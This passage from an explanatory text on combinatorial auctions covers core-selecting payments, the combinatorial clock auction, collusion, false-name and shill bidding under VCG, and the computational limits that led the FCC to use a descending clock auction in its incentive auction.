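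When bidder 2 lowers its bid, its payment falls by half as much. Abhishek and Hajek (2012) show in *On the Incentive to Deviate in Core Selecting Combinatorial Auctions* that every core-selecting rule has this problem. For any number of winners w ≥ 2, there is an auction in which some winner's payment rises at least 1 − 1/w times as fast as its bid. This lower bound is one-half with two winners and nine-tenths with ten, which is close to pay-as-bid.

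However, a bidder can gain only a limited amount by misreporting. Core payments are never lower than VCG payments, so no false report can give a bidder more than it would get by being honest under VCG. Day and Raghavan conclude that a bidder can gain at most the difference between the core payment it would make if honest and its VCG payment. For bidder 2, the limit is 4.5 − 3 = 1.5. It gets almost all of this by bidding just over 3, though it would then lose if either bidder 3 or bidder 4 had bid slightly more.

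This limit is also a reason to choose the lowest total payment in the core. In one of Day and Raghavan's examples, three winners have VCG payments of 10 each. One loser offers 28 for the items won by the first two, and another offers 26 for the items won by the first and third. Payments of 16, 12 and 10 are in the core and have the lowest possible total, 38. A rule that instead minimizes the largest increase for any one winner charges 14, 14 and 12, a total of 40. The winners' possible gains from misreporting are 6, 2 and 0 under the first set of payments and 4, 4 and 2 under the second. The first set reduces the total possible gain but gives the first winner more reason to misreport. Day and Raghavan favor minimizing the total payment partly because, under the other rule, the winners could agree to bid so that they paid the lower total, and compensate any winner who paid more as a result.

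Minimum-revenue core rules also keep the seller's revenue from falling when a bidder raises its bids or a new bidder arrives, as Day and Milgrom prove. In the auction of A, B and C, the seller collects 17 whether bidder 2 bids 4 or 6. These rules produce the VCG payments whenever those are in the core, so when the items are substitutes and everyone else bids honestly, a bidder should too.

These guarantees apply to the bids rather than to the true values. Day and Milgrom show that if bidders know one another's values, they can shade their bids and still reach an efficient outcome in the true core. For example, bidder 1 could bid 12.5 and bidder 2 could bid 4.5, just matching the losers. These bids are an equilibrium under every core-selecting rule, including pay-as-bid, provided ties go to the efficient winners. But bidders seldom know their rivals' values, and if they guess wrong, the allocation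 may be inefficient.

*Core-competitive Auctions* (2015) instead studies auctions that keep honest bidding optimal and are designed to bring in revenue close to the core minimum, without requiring the outcome to be in the core.

### The combinatorial clock auction

Governments have used core-selecting payments mostly to sell spectrum. *Weakest Bidder Types and New Core-Selecting Combinatorial Auctions* (2025) says that these auctions have raised many billions of dollars in the United Kingdom and elsewhere. It also cites a suggestion that a core-selecting rule could have avoided some of the zero payments in the FCC's incentive auction, though the rule would have caused practical difficulties at other stages.

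The best-known format is the combinatorial clock auction, which Ausubel, Cramton and Milgrom proposed in 2006. It begins with a clock phase, in which the auctioneer raises prices and bidders say what they would buy. This helps bidders discover which bundles are worth bidding on. They then submit sealed bids for as many bundles as they like. The auctioneer computes the winners and their Vickrey payments, and raises the payments if the outcome is outside the core. *Are Dynamic Vickrey Auctions Practical?* (Levin and Skrzypacz, 2014) lists eight countries that had sold spectrum this way: Australia, Austria, Canada, Denmark, Ireland, the Netherlands, Switzerland and the UK.

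Levin and Skrzypacz criticize the link between the two phases. An activity rule requires bidders' final bids to be consistent with their clock bids, to stop them from hiding their demand until the end. If the clock phase ends with demand equal to supply, no final bid the rule allows can change the allocation. Because a winner's Vickrey payment doesn't depend on its own bids, a bidder's final bids can then affect only what its rivals pay, and it has no financial reason to make them truthful.

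We can see how much this matters by rescaling their example. Two bidders compete for shares of a block of spectrum, which the auctioneer can divide into any percentages. For each of them, the next percentage point is worth 200 minus the number of points it already has. The clock price starts at 100 a point, when each bidder wants the whole block. It stops at 150, when each wants half. Bidder 1's payment for its half then depends on how bidder 2 behaves:

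- **Bidder 2 makes no new final bids.** Its clock bids stand at 100 × 100 = 10,000 for the whole block and 150 × 50 = 7,500 for half. Bidder 1 pays the difference, 2,500.
- **Bidder 2 reports what the other half is really worth to it.** Bidder 1 pays 6,250, the true Vickrey payment.
- **Bidder 2 pretends to want the whole block until the price reaches 150.** It can then bid 15,000 for the whole block, and bidder 1 pays 7,500.

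Bidder 2 gets the same share at the same price in all three cases, but bidder 1's best strategy depends on what it expects. If it expects bidder 2 to make no new final bids, it should exaggerate its demand in the clock phase and take two-thirds of the block. If it expects to pay the full clock price, it should understate its demand. Either response makes the allocation inefficient.

Bidders in real auctions have shown similar differences in behavior. In a British sale of 10–40 GHz licences in 2008, only two of the ten bidders made final bids on many bundles. In the UK's 2013 auction, Vodafone bid on 94 bundles in the final round and Telefonica on only six. In Austria the same year, three companies submitted more than 4,000 final bids, over 65% of them for the largest bundles the rules allowed. The companies paid about €2 billion, and the Austrian regulator estimated that they would have paid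 about €1 billion without the bids for very large bundles. It is impossible to tell from the bids alone whether the companies wanted such large bundles or were trying to raise each other's payments. But the total was close to what they would have paid at the final clock prices, and Vickrey payments based on honest bids would normally be lower.

One reply is to tighten the activity rule. In 2013, Ausubel and Baranov proposed requiring a bidder's choices to be consistent with one another throughout the clock phase and using those choices to fill in its final bids. Levin and Skrzypacz agree that this would prevent the very low payments in their model, but say that bidders could still exaggerate their demand during the clock phase. Another reply is that other formats have faults too. When winners pay the clock prices, large bidders understate their demand to keep prices down, and bidders who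 want bundles face exposure risk. Levin and Skrzypacz accept this, and add that sealed-bid Vickrey auctions share the weakness they identified, since bidders have little reason to work out honest bids for bundles they are almost certain not to win.

The trade publication PolicyTracker reported in *Incentive auctions* (May 2020) that the combinatorial clock auction "has declined in popularity". *Beyond Revenue and Welfare* (2025) still names it as one of two iterative formats that regulators have adopted for spectrum auctions.

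### A fairer division within the core

Even when the VCG outcome is in the core, the seller may get nothing. In an example from Maniyar's paper of November 2026, three identical licences are for sale and two buyers want one each, with values of 10 and 8. Neither pays anything because there are enough licences for both. No group can block this outcome, but it gives the buyers the entire surplus of 18. If they paid 4 and 2 respectively, each buyer would keep a surplus of 6 and the seller would also get 6. That outcome is in the core too.

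Maniyar looks for the most equal division in the core, counting the seller as one of the players. He uses a demanding test called Lorenz dominance. One division of a total passes this test against another if its poorest player gets at least as much, its two poorest players together get at least as much, and so on up the list. Often neither of two divisions passes against the other. But Maniyar proves that if the VCG outcome is in the core, exactly one core division passes against all the rest. The seller gets an amount σ, and each buyer gets either σ or its Vickrey discount, whichever is smaller. The value of σ comes from the equation

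σ + (sum over buyers of the smaller of σ and the buyer's discount) = V(N).

Suppose one buyer values item A at 60, and two others value item B at 40 and 30. Under VCG, the first buyer pays nothing for A and the second pays 30 for B, so the three buyers' discounts are 60, 10 and 0. The equation becomes σ + σ + 10 + 0 = 100, so σ is 45. The first buyer now pays 15 for A, the second still pays 30, and the seller collects 45 instead of 30. In general, the seller gets at least an equal share of the total and never less than any buyer.

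This division gives buyers a reason to lie. If the first buyer claimed that A was worth only 20, V(N) would be 60 and σ would be 30. The buyer's reported discount of 20 would then be below σ, so it would pay nothing. Maniyar shows that no efficient auction can make honesty a dominant strategy and always produce this division, unless the division always coincides with the VCG outcome.

He therefore proposes a bargaining game to settle the payments after the items have gone to the efficient winners. The seller proposes a division, and any buyer may reject it and leave with an amount that depends on how much the seller asked for. In one example, the total is 100, the two buyers' discounts are 60 and 20, and the fair division gives the seller 40. If the seller asks for only 30, hoping to settle cheaply with the first buyer and keep more later, that buyer can leave with 50 and the seller ends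 up with 30. If the seller asks for 60, the first buyer can leave with 60 and the seller ends up with 20. The seller can do no better than the fair share of 40. But the game requires everyone to know the buyers' values, and a seller usually holds an auction because it does not know them.

### Deficits in exchanges

In an exchange, where sellers also report their values, VCG can run a deficit, as Vickrey found with his marketing agency. Buyers pay less than the market-clearing price and sellers receive more, so whoever runs the exchange has to cover the difference.

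Suppose two buyers want one unit each and value it at 10 and 8, while two sellers have one unit each and value it at 4 and 6. All four should trade, for a total gain of 8. Any price from 6 to 8 would clear the market. Under VCG, each buyer pays 6 and each seller receives 8, so the exchange takes in 12 and pays out 16. The traders' marginal contributions are 4 and 2 for the buyers and 4 and 2 for the sellers, which add up to 12, or 4 more than the total gain.

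Day and Raghavan describe a 2001 proposal by Parkes and colleagues for exchanges that have no subsidy. It keeps the efficient trades and chooses payments that balance the budget while staying close to VCG payments. Parkes and colleagues came to favor a "threshold rule", which minimizes the largest difference between any trader's payment and its VCG payment. In the example, each of the four traders does 1 worse than under VCG, so both buyers pay 7 and both sellers receive 7.

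As with core-selecting payments, bidding honestly is no longer a dominant strategy. If the buyer who values a unit at 8 bids 7, the same trades take place and VCG would still charge each buyer 6. But the sellers would receive only 7 each, so the deficit would be 2 rather than 4. Each trader would give up 0.5 to cover it, and the buyer would pay 6.5 instead of 7.

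## Collusion and false identities

The proof that honest bidding is optimal holds all other bids fixed, so it covers one bidder lying alone but not several bidders lying together. Under generalized Vickrey payments, winner i pays V(N without i) minus the total of the other accepted bids. If a second winner raises its bid by 1, that total rises by 1, while V(N without i) rises by at most 1 and often not at all, so winner i's payment falls or stays the same. The second winner risks little by helping, because its own bid does not affect what it pays for its bundle.

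### Losing bidders who win together

In the auction of A, B and C, bidders 1 and 2 win with honest bids of 14 for AB and 6 for C, while bidders 3 and 4 lose with honest bids of 5 for A and 12 for BC. Suppose the losers agree to bid 9 and 16 instead. Their total of 25 beats the 20 from bidders 1 and 2. If either colluder were absent, the best total would be 20, so bidder 3 pays 20 − 16 = 4 for A and bidder 4 pays 20 − 9 = 11 for BC, each 1 less than its honest bid.

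The items now go to bidders who value them at 17 in total rather than 20. The seller collects 15 instead of 14, so it has no financial reason to object. Bidders 1 and 2 each lose a profit of 3.

Higher bids would save the conspirators more. If they bid 14 and 20, bidder 3 pays nothing and bidder 4 pays 6, which is what bidder 2 offered for C. In a variant of the two-licence example from Ausubel and Milgrom, the two bidders who want a single licence now value it at only $0.5 billion each, so they should lose to the rival who offers $2 billion for the pair. If each of them bids $2 billion instead, they win both licences and pay nothing.

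Neither conspirator can gain by breaking the agreement. If bidder 4 bids 16, bidder 3 pays 4 for A whether it bids 9 or its true value of 5. But bidder 4 loses money if bidder 3 bids 5, because the pair still wins with a total of 21 and bidder 4 pays 20 − 5 = 15 for a bundle worth 12. Ausubel and Milgrom prove that losing bidders cannot profit from such schemes when the items are substitutes for every bidder.

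### Winning bidders who pay less

Bidders 1 and 2 can use the same method to pay less for what they would have won anyway. If they bid 17 and 12 instead of 14 and 6, bidder 1 pays 5 and bidder 2 pays nothing. The allocation remains efficient, but the seller's cash revenue falls from 14 to 5. In general, the winners withdraw all their bids except those on the bundles they win, and raise those bids far enough. *Optimal Shill Bidding in the VCG Mechanism* (Sher 2008) shows that a group of winners can't do better than this without changing who gets what.

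Colluding bidders can lower their payments just by withdrawing bids, even when the items are substitutes. *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2002) gives an example with two bidders and two items. The first bidder values A at 10, B at 9 and the pair at 18. The second values A at 9, B at 10 and the pair at 18. If both bid truthfully, each wins its favorite item and pays 18 − 10 = 8. If each bids only on its favorite, both pay nothing.

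Such agreements are easier to keep under Vickrey's rule than under pay-as-bid. Rothkopf, following a 1985 paper by Robinson, imagines two bidders who value an item at $100 and $90. The first offers the second a bribe to let it win for $10. In a sealed pay-as-bid auction, the first bidder must bid $10, and the second can betray it by bidding $11. In a Vickrey auction, the first bidder can safely bid $100, because if the second bids $90, it still loses and forfeits the bribe.

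Buyers and sellers can also conspire against whoever runs an exchange. Rothkopf describes a concern that Hobbs and colleagues raised in 2000 about electricity markets. A power supplier and a power user connected to the grid at the same point could both exaggerate their quantities to increase what the operator owes them. An operator that measured only the net flow at that point would not notice the exaggeration.

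### One bidder under several names

A bidder can collude alone by posing as several bidders. In Rothkopf's example, bidder 1 values three items together at $2, bidder 2 values them together at $3, and neither has any use for fewer. If both bid honestly, bidder 2 wins and pays $2. If bidder 2 instead enters under three names and bids $1 for a different item under each, the bids are the same as in Rothkopf's example of three small bidders who win and pay nothing, so bidder 2 gets all three items for free.

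Under one name, bidder 2's discount is the amount its bids jointly add to the total value, which is 3 − 2 = 1. If it bids under three names, each name's discount is the amount its bid adds when the other two are already present, and these discounts total 3. Splitting the bid increases the discount because all three bids are needed to beat bidder 1. When items are substitutes, the separate contributions never add up to more than the joint one, so splitting a bid saves nothing.

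In one of Sher's examples, unlike Rothkopf's, the items go to the wrong bidder. Bob values either of two items at $1 and the pair at $4, while Ann values each item at $1.50 and the pair at $3. Bob should win both. But if Ann enters under two names and uses each to bid $3.50 on a different item, she wins both for $1 each and gains $1.

Sher finds that if the items are purely complements for Ann's rivals taken together, she pays least by bidding on each item under a separate name. If the items are a mixture of complements and substitutes for them, she should use some names to bid on bundles, and finding the cheapest split can be as hard as winner determination.

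Ann also risks overpaying. If Bob had bid $3 for each item and $6 for the pair, her two false names would have won both items at $3 each, and she would have paid $6 for a pair worth $3. Sher proves that when false names are possible, bidders have no dominant strategy. Using false names is sometimes better than bidding honestly, but no scheme with false names always does at least as well as honesty.

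### Why no efficient auction is immune

Yokoo and colleagues call an auction false-name-proof if bidding honestly under a single name is a dominant strategy even for bidders who could use several. They prove that no efficient combinatorial auction is false-name-proof in general. Their argument works for any payment rule. A numerical version has three steps, and in each one a rival bids 12 for items A and B together.

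1. One bidder values A at 10, and another values B at 10. Efficiency requires that they win. The first would still win with any bid just above 2, and it can't be charged more than that bid. If honesty is optimal, it therefore pays at most about 2 when it bids 10. The same is true of the second bidder, so they pay at most about 4 in total.
2. A single bidder values A and B at 10 each and the pair at 20. It could pose as the two bidders in step 1 and pay about 4. If false names are to be useless, the auction must charge it no more than that when it bids under one name.
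3. A single bidder values A and B at 5 each and the pair at 10. Efficiency requires that the rival win. But this bidder could claim to be the bidder in step 2 and get the pair for about 4, so honesty is not optimal.

Yokoo and colleagues prove that VCG is false-name-proof if the amount any group of new bidders adds to the best total never increases as other bidders join. This condition always holds when the items are substitutes for every bidder. It must hold for the bids as well as the true values, because one bidder's irrational bid could make false names profitable for another.

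A bidder can profit from using false names under the weaker condition that every bidder has submodular values, meaning that an extra item is worth less to a bidder the more items it already has. *Optimal Mechanism Design for Agents with DSL Strategies* (Gafni and Tennenholtz, 2022) points to an example.

### What false-name-proof auctions give up

The simplest false-name-proof auction sells everything as one lot at the second-highest bid. This wastes value whenever the items would be worth more divided among several bidders. *Robust Combinatorial Auction Protocol against False-name Bids* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2002) describes a less wasteful design, the Leveled Division Set protocol, which uses reserve prices to decide whether to sell items together or separately.

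Suppose two items, A and B, each have a reserve price of 50. The auctioneer first counts the bidders who offer at least 100 for the pair.

- If there are two or more, the highest bidder buys the pair at the second-highest bid.
- If there are none, the auctioneer sells A and B separately, at no less than 50 each.
- If there is exactly one, that bidder gets the better of two deals: the pair for 100, or whatever it would have won in separate sales. Nobody else gets anything.

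False names don't help. A bidder who wins A and B under two names pays at least 50 for each, or at least 100 in total. It can win both this way only if no rival has offered 100 for the pair, and in that case it could have bought the pair for 100 under its own name.

The protocol can fail to maximize total value. In one example, bidder 1 values A at 80 and the pair A and B at 110, bidder 2 values B at 80 and the pair at 105, and bidder 3 values A at 60. Giving A to bidder 1 and B to bidder 2 would produce a total value of 160, but the protocol sells the pair to bidder 1 for 105, which produces only 110. If bidder 2 valued the pair at only 80, bidder 1 would buy A for 60 and B would go unsold, although bidder 2 would pay up to 80 for it. The auctioneer has to refuse to sell B to bidder 2 in that case, because otherwise bidder 2 could get B when the pair was worth 105 to them by claiming that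 it was worth only 80.

Yokoo and colleagues simulated auctions of two items with ten bidders, each of whom wanted either a single item or only the pair. When the two kinds of bidder were equally likely, efficient allocations had an average value of 1.79, while always selling the pair as one lot achieved 1.66. When 70% of bidders on average wanted a single item, the figures were 1.78 and 1.50. The new protocol did better than always selling one lot when its reserve prices were well chosen, but poorly chosen reserve prices can leave items unsold.

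*VCG Under False-name Attacks* (Gafni, Lavi and Tennenholtz, 2019) cites a proof that, under reasonable conditions, no false-name-proof auction of m items can guarantee more than 2/(m + 1) of the best possible value. That is two-thirds with two items and one-fifth with nine. *False-name-Proof Combinatorial Auction Mechanisms* (Yokoo, 2010) reports that one design achieves this limit.

### Whether VCG is still the better choice

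Alkalay-Houlihan and Vetta (2014), in *False-Name Bidding and Economic Efficiency in Combinatorial Auctions*, argue that a seller might do better to keep VCG and tolerate some cheating. They prove that if the items complement one another only to a limited degree, VCG equilibria with false names still achieve at least a fixed fraction of the best possible value, however many items there are. A cheating bidder may gain a lot, but mostly at the seller's expense. This is a stronger argument for a government that cares about efficiency than for a private seller who needs the money.

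Uncertainty about rivals also discourages false names. In an example from Gafni and colleagues (with the numbers multiplied by ten), a bidder values a pair of identical items at 10. If its rival bids 8 for the pair, the bidder pays 8 under one name, but only 3 + 3 = 6 if it uses two names and bids 5 for one item under each. If the rival instead bids 4 for a single item, the bidder pays 4 under one name and 4 + 4 = 8 under two, because each name is charged for displacing the rival.

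With two bidders and two identical items, honest bidding is provably an equilibrium whenever each bidder has at least a two-thirds chance of wanting only one item, whatever the distribution of values. With three or more bidders, no such threshold works for every distribution. In the computed cases, adding bidders made honest equilibria harder to sustain.

Gafni and Tennenholtz assume a more cautious kind of bidder, which compares two strategies only in the cases where their payoffs differ and prefers the one with the better worst case. Such a bidder avoids bidding above its value, because it could lose money, and below its value, because it could miss a profitable purchase. They prove that if bids come in small fixed steps, the allocation is efficient even when such bidders use several names. The result does not cover a bidder that knows its rivals well enough to take the risk.

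### Mergers that the payments discourage

A merger is the reverse of false-name bidding, since several bidders become one. When splitting a bid lowers the total payment, merging the separate bids raises it, as it would for the two licence winners who paid nothing as separate companies. In the auction of A, B and C, bidders 1 and 2 pay a total of 14 separately. If they merged, they would pay the full 17 that bidders 3 and 4 offer, so they would merge only if that added more than 3 to the value of the items.

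Sher separates two effects of merging. First, the companies stop competing with each other, which in this case would lower their payments from 14 to 5, as when bidders 1 and 2 collude. Second, they bid as one company, which raises the payments from 5 to 17. Merging is unattractive here because the second effect is larger.

When rivals see the items as substitutes, bidding as one company never raises the cost, so both effects favor a merger. The two bidders who each paid 8 for their favorite item would pay nothing if they merged, because they would have no competitors. Substitutes therefore remove the incentive to use false names but strengthen the incentive to merge. Sher notes that such a merger reduces the seller's revenue without making the allocation less efficient.

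### Fake bids by the seller

The seller can use a false name too. Rothkopf points out that if the two highest bids for an item are $15 and $10, an invented bid of $14 raises the winner's payment from $10 to $14. Such fake bids are called shill bids, a term Sher also uses for bidders' false names.

When bidders can bid on bundles, one fake bid can cut several discounts at once. In the auction of A, B and C, suppose the seller invents a bid of 7.90 for A. Together with bidder 4's bid of 12, it totals 19.90, just below the winning total of 20. The discounts for bidders 1 and 2 each fall from 3 to 0.10, and the seller collects 19.80 instead of 14.

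A seller who has seen the bids can do this safely, but one who is guessing may set the fake bid too high. If the fake bid were 8.10, the invented bidder and bidder 4 would win, and the seller would collect only 11.90 from bidder 4 and be left with A. Handing the bids to a trusted third party therefore makes the fraud riskier, but Rothkopf warns that a seller with a good idea of the highest bids can still have an ally submit a fake bid.

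In *Shill-Proof Auctions* (2024), Komo, Kominers and Roughgarden study which auctions give the seller no reason to use shill bidders. They cite a 2020 finding by Chen and colleagues that nearly 10% of bidders on eBay Motors were shills. The paper's results apply to single-item auctions and assume that bidders' values are drawn independently from the same known distribution.

An auction is strongly shill-proof if even a seller who knows every bidder's value cannot profit from a fake bid. Among auctions in which everyone sees every action, only the Dutch auction with a suitable reserve price is strongly shill-proof and maximizes expected revenue. The price only falls until someone bids, so a fake bid ends the sale and leaves the seller with the item. But bidders must guess how long to wait, which is the problem Vickrey wanted to remove.

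A weaker standard requires only that shill bids bring no profit on average. An ascending auction with the right reserve price meets this standard and also encourages honest bidding. Komo and colleagues prove, however, that no revenue-maximizing sealed-bid auction can do both. The second-price auction encourages honest bidding but can leave shill bids profitable, while the sealed pay-as-bid auction makes shill bids unprofitable but doesn't encourage honest bidding.

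### Defences

Checking identities is the most direct defence against false names. It is more practical in a spectrum sale with a few large companies than in an online auction where a new email address is free. Sher mentions a 2007 proposal by Conitzer to verify only some identities, though even that may be infeasible. Identity checks also don't prevent agreements between separate companies. Rothkopf concludes that a seller is safe only with "complete control of the identities and contractual arrangements" of all the bidders.

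Publishing the bids lets anyone recompute the winners and their discounts and catch a misreported total, but it does not show whether a losing bid was sincere. If the seller also publishes names, an invented bidder is easier to expose, but a real company could still have bid as a favor to the seller. Publication also reveals the winners' values to their suppliers and lets conspirators check that their partners bid as agreed.

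Cryptographic verification avoids these problems by keeping the bids secret, and it prevents the auctioneer from altering bids after receiving them. But a correct computation can still include a fake bid. Komo and colleagues distinguish between an auctioneer who misreports real bids and one who adds false ones, and they cite several recent papers that use cryptographic tools against misreporting.

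The seller can also adopt a core-selecting payment rule, which requires winners to match what any losing group offers. Bidders 3 and 4 would then have to pay at least 20 for items they value at 17, and Rothkopf's bidder with three names would have to pay $2. However, honest bidding would no longer be a dominant strategy. The rule also would not stop two winners from each pretending to want only one item, because no losing bid would remain for them to match.

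## What exact payments cost to compute

To compute exact generalized Vickrey payments in a sale with 100 winners, the auctioneer has to solve 101 winner determination problems, one to choose the winners and one more for each winner. The problems for individual winners don't depend on each other's results, so the auctioneer can solve them at the same time on separate computers, which saves time but doesn't reduce the total amount of computing.

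A payment can be hard to compute even when the winner is obvious. Suppose a fifth bidder joined the auction of A, B and C and bid 100 for all three items. It would win, since the other four bids add up to only 37. But its payment is the highest total the auction could reach without it, so the auctioneer would still have to solve the original four-bidder problem to find that the new bidder owes 20.

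### Winner determination as an integer program

Conitzer (2009), in *Auction Protocols*, writes winner determination as an integer program, which is a maximization problem whose variables must be whole numbers. Each bid has a variable x that equals 1 if the auctioneer accepts the bid and 0 if not. Each item has a constraint that stops the auctioneer from selling it twice. For the four-bidder auction, the program is:

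Maximize 14x₁ + 6x₂ + 5x₃ + 12x₄, subject to

- x₁ + x₃ ≤ 1 (item A)
- x₁ + x₄ ≤ 1 (item B)
- x₂ + x₄ ≤ 1 (item C)
- each x is 0 or 1.

The solution is x₁ = x₂ = 1 and x₃ = x₄ = 0, for a total of 20. To find V(N without 1), the auctioneer sets x₁ to 0 and solves the program again.

The same program can handle a bidder who wants only one of several bundles. Suppose bidder 2 would take C for 6 or A for 4, but not both. The auctioneer invents an item D and adds it to both bundles, making the bids 6 for CD and 4 for AD. There is only one D, so the auctioneer can't accept both. No other bid includes D, so adding it doesn't restrict the other bidders.

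The difficulty comes from the requirement that each x be a whole number. If the auctioneer could accept fractions of bids, the program would be linear, and computers can solve even large linear programs quickly. But the solution may not be an allocation the auctioneer can use. In Conitzer's example, three bidders each bid 2, one for AB, one for AC and one for BC. Accepting half of every bid gives a total of 3, but any two of the bundles share an item, so the auctioneer can accept only one whole bid, for a total of 2.

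### Why the problem is hard

Winner determination is at least as hard as set packing, the problem of finding how many sets one can choose from a list without any two overlapping. A set packing problem becomes an auction if each element is an item and each set is a bundle for which a different bidder bids 1. Bids can win together exactly when their sets don't overlap, so V(N) is the largest number of sets that can be chosen.

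A fast method for every auction would therefore be a fast method for every set packing problem. A method is fast here if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Set packing is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would also give fast methods for many other problems, such as scheduling and routing, for which nobody knows one. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, a conjecture written as P ≠ NP.

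Even getting close to the best total is hard. If P ≠ NP, no fast method can guarantee a fraction of the best total much larger than 1/√m, where m is the number of items. *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices* (Nisan and Segal, 2006) describes a greedy method by Lehmann and colleagues that guarantees 1/√m, which is a tenth of the best total when there are 100 items. The method divides each bid by the square root of the number of items in its bundle, then accepts bids from the highest ratio down, skipping any that share an item with a bid already accepted.

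These are worst-case results, and many real auctions are much easier. Commercial software often solves large integer programs exactly. When there are few items, another exact method works with any number of bids. The auctioneer finds the best total for each single item, then for each pair, and so on up to the full set. For each set, the auctioneer compares the highest bid for the whole set with the best totals from splitting it in two. In the four-bidder auction, the best totals are 5 for A, 14 for AB, 6 for C and 12 for BC. For ABC, the auctioneer compares splits such as 14 + 6 and 5 + 12, and finds that the best total is 20. According to Conitzer, the work grows in proportion to 3^m, where m is the number of items. This is about 59,000 for 10 items and 3.5 billion for 20.

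### How many values bidders must report

Before the auctioneer can compute anything, bidders must report their values for bundles of items. With m items there are 2^m − 1 bundles, so a bidder in a 30-item sale would need to report more than a billion values. A good bidding language can shorten the list. For example, a bidder who values each bundle at the sum of its items' values needs only 30 bids, if the auctioneer may accept any number of them.

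Nisan and Segal prove that if two bidders may have any values, every procedure that always finds the efficient allocation, in any bidding language, must sometimes communicate at least 2^m − 1 numbers, as many as a full list of one bidder's values. This is true even if both bidders are honest and answer questions one at a time, as they do when an auctioneer announces prices.

A case with two items shows why:

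| | A | B | A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bidder 1's value | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| Bidder 2's value | 6 | 7 | 10 |

All four ways of dividing the items between the bidders have a total value of 10. If any one of bidder 1's three values were slightly higher, one division would be better than the others. The auctioneer therefore needs a precise limit on each of the three values to be sure that a division is efficient. For any values bidder 1 has, some values for bidder 2 produce the same kind of tie, so with m items the auctioneer needs such limits on 2^m − 1 values.

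Even an approximate answer can require a lot of communication. With two bidders, the seller can guarantee half of the best total value by selling all the items as one lot to the higher bidder. Nisan and Segal show that any procedure with a better guarantee needs communication that grows exponentially with the number of items. For 30 items, the procedure needs at least 155 million bits.

The seller needs less communication if it knows something about the bidders' values. When the items are substitutes for every bidder, the seller can find the efficient allocation with a manageable amount of communication. Exact efficiency still takes exponential communication if the only restriction is that each extra item is worth less than the one before. When the m items are identical, a bidder has only m values to report, and the communication needed for an approximate answer with a fixed margin of error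 grows only with the logarithm of m.

In practice, bidders leave most bundles out, so even a perfectly computed discount is exact only for the bids that the auctioneer received.

### Why small errors matter

A discount is usually a small difference between two large totals, so a small error in either total can cause a large error in the discount. In the four-bidder auction, bidder 1's discount is 20 − 17 = 3. If the second solve fell 5% short and returned 16.15 instead of 17, the discount would be 3.85, or 28% too high, and bidder 1 would pay 10.15 instead of 11.

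No set of these four bids adds up to 16.15, but a real shortcut can cause an even larger error. The greedy method finds the correct winners in this auction, for a total of 20, and the correct total of 17 without bidder 1. Without bidder 2, however, it first accepts bidder 1's bid of 14, which has the highest ratio, and then cannot add any other bid. It misses the total of 17 from bidders 3 and 4. This raises bidder 2's discount from 3 to 6, so bidder 2 pays nothing for C. Errors like this can also give bidders a reason to misreport their values.

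The problem gets worse as the number of bidders grows, because each bidder contributes a smaller share of the total. A 1% error in V(N) equals the average winner's entire bid if there are 100 winners, and ten times that if there are 1,000.

### The US incentive auction

The FCC faced this problem in the incentive auction, where it had to buy out some television stations and fit the rest into fewer channels without too much interference. Leyton-Brown, Milgrom and Segal, who advised on the design, explain in *Economics and computer science of a radio spectrum reallocation* (2017) why the FCC did not use VCG payments.

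When the auctioneer is buying, VCG pays each departing station the extra value that its departure allows the other stations to keep on the air. Suppose one channel is left for three stations in a row. The middle station interferes with both neighbors, which don't interfere with each other. The middle station is worth 12 and the outer ones 4 and 5, so it is efficient to keep the middle station and buy the other two. If the station worth 4 leaves, the others can keep a value of 12 on the air. If it had to stay, only the station worth 5 could stay with it. VCG therefore pays it 12 − 5 = 7. The other outer station gets 12 − 4 = 8.

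The real problem involved nearly 3,000 American and Canadian stations and 2.7 million restrictions on which pairs could use which channels. Even checking whether a set of stations can fit into the available channels is NP-hard. VCG would have required the FCC to find the most valuable set that fits and then solve a similar problem for every station it bought. The auction took 175 stations off the air. With the same number of winners, VCG would have required solving 176 national problems. Leyton-Brown and his co-authors could not solve even one exactly, given weeks on powerful computers.

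An approximate solution was not good enough either. In *Clock Auctions and Radio Spectrum Reallocation* (2020), Milgrom and Segal calculate that with 2,000 stations, a 1% error in one of the two totals changes a station's price by 20 times the value of an average station. Equal errors in both totals would cancel, but nothing ensures that the errors will be equal. Leyton-Brown and colleagues found that the approximate prices they could compute might be wrong by several orders of magnitude.

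Broadcasters could not have checked the results, because the law required the FCC to keep bids confidential. The slides *Deferred Acceptance Auctions Without Optimization* (Milgrom and Segal, 2017) include a mock letter inviting a broadcaster to take part in a Vickrey auction. The letter praises the procedure for making honesty optimal, but says of the calculations that "we cannot guarantee that they will be exactly correct".

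The FCC instead used a descending clock auction, which never needs to find a maximum:

1. The FCC offers each station a high price to go off the air. The offer is a common base price multiplied by a score, which is higher for stations that reach more people or could interfere with more stations.
2. As the base price falls, software checks each station in turn to see whether it would still fit into the remaining channels if it refused to sell.
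3. If the station would fit, the FCC lowers its offer. The station can accept the lower offer for now or leave the auction for good and keep broadcasting.
4. If the station would not fit, or if the software runs out of time, the FCC freezes its offer.
5. When no offer can fall any further, the FCC buys the stations that have not left, at their last offers.

Suppose the middle station in the three-station example has a score of 2 and the others have scores of 1. When the base price falls to 6, the middle station's offer reaches its value of 12, so the station leaves the auction. The outer stations no longer fit, so their offers freeze at 6 each. The FCC buys the same two stations as under VCG but pays 12 instead of 15.

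The clock auction can also buy the wrong stations. If the middle station is worth 9.5, buying the outer stations, which are worth 9 together, is still efficient. But the station worth 5 leaves the auction when the base price reaches 5, while the middle station's offer is still 10. The middle station no longer fits, so the FCC buys it for 10 and loses about 6% more value than necessary.

The software had to check whether a station would fit, which is much easier than finding a maximum. In simulations, a specially designed program completed more than 96% of these checks within a minute, compared with less than 40% for the best commercial integer-programming package. When the program runs out of time, the FCC may pay more than it needs to, but a station still cannot do better than staying in until its offer falls below its value.

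To compare the two methods, Newman, Leyton-Brown and colleagues (2017), in *Assessing Economic Outcomes in Simulated Reverse Clock Auctions for Radio Spectrum*, simulated both on a problem small enough to solve exactly. It covered 202 stations in and around New York City, with about 70,000 interference restrictions. Milgrom and Segal give the results of five simulations with randomly drawn station values:

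| | VCG | Clock auction |
|---|---|---|
| Average computing time | More than 90 processor-days | 1.5 processor-hours |
| Value of stations taken off the air | Lowest possible | 5% higher on average (range 0.8% to 10%) |
| Total paid to stations | Full VCG payments | 24% lower on average (range 14% to 30%) |

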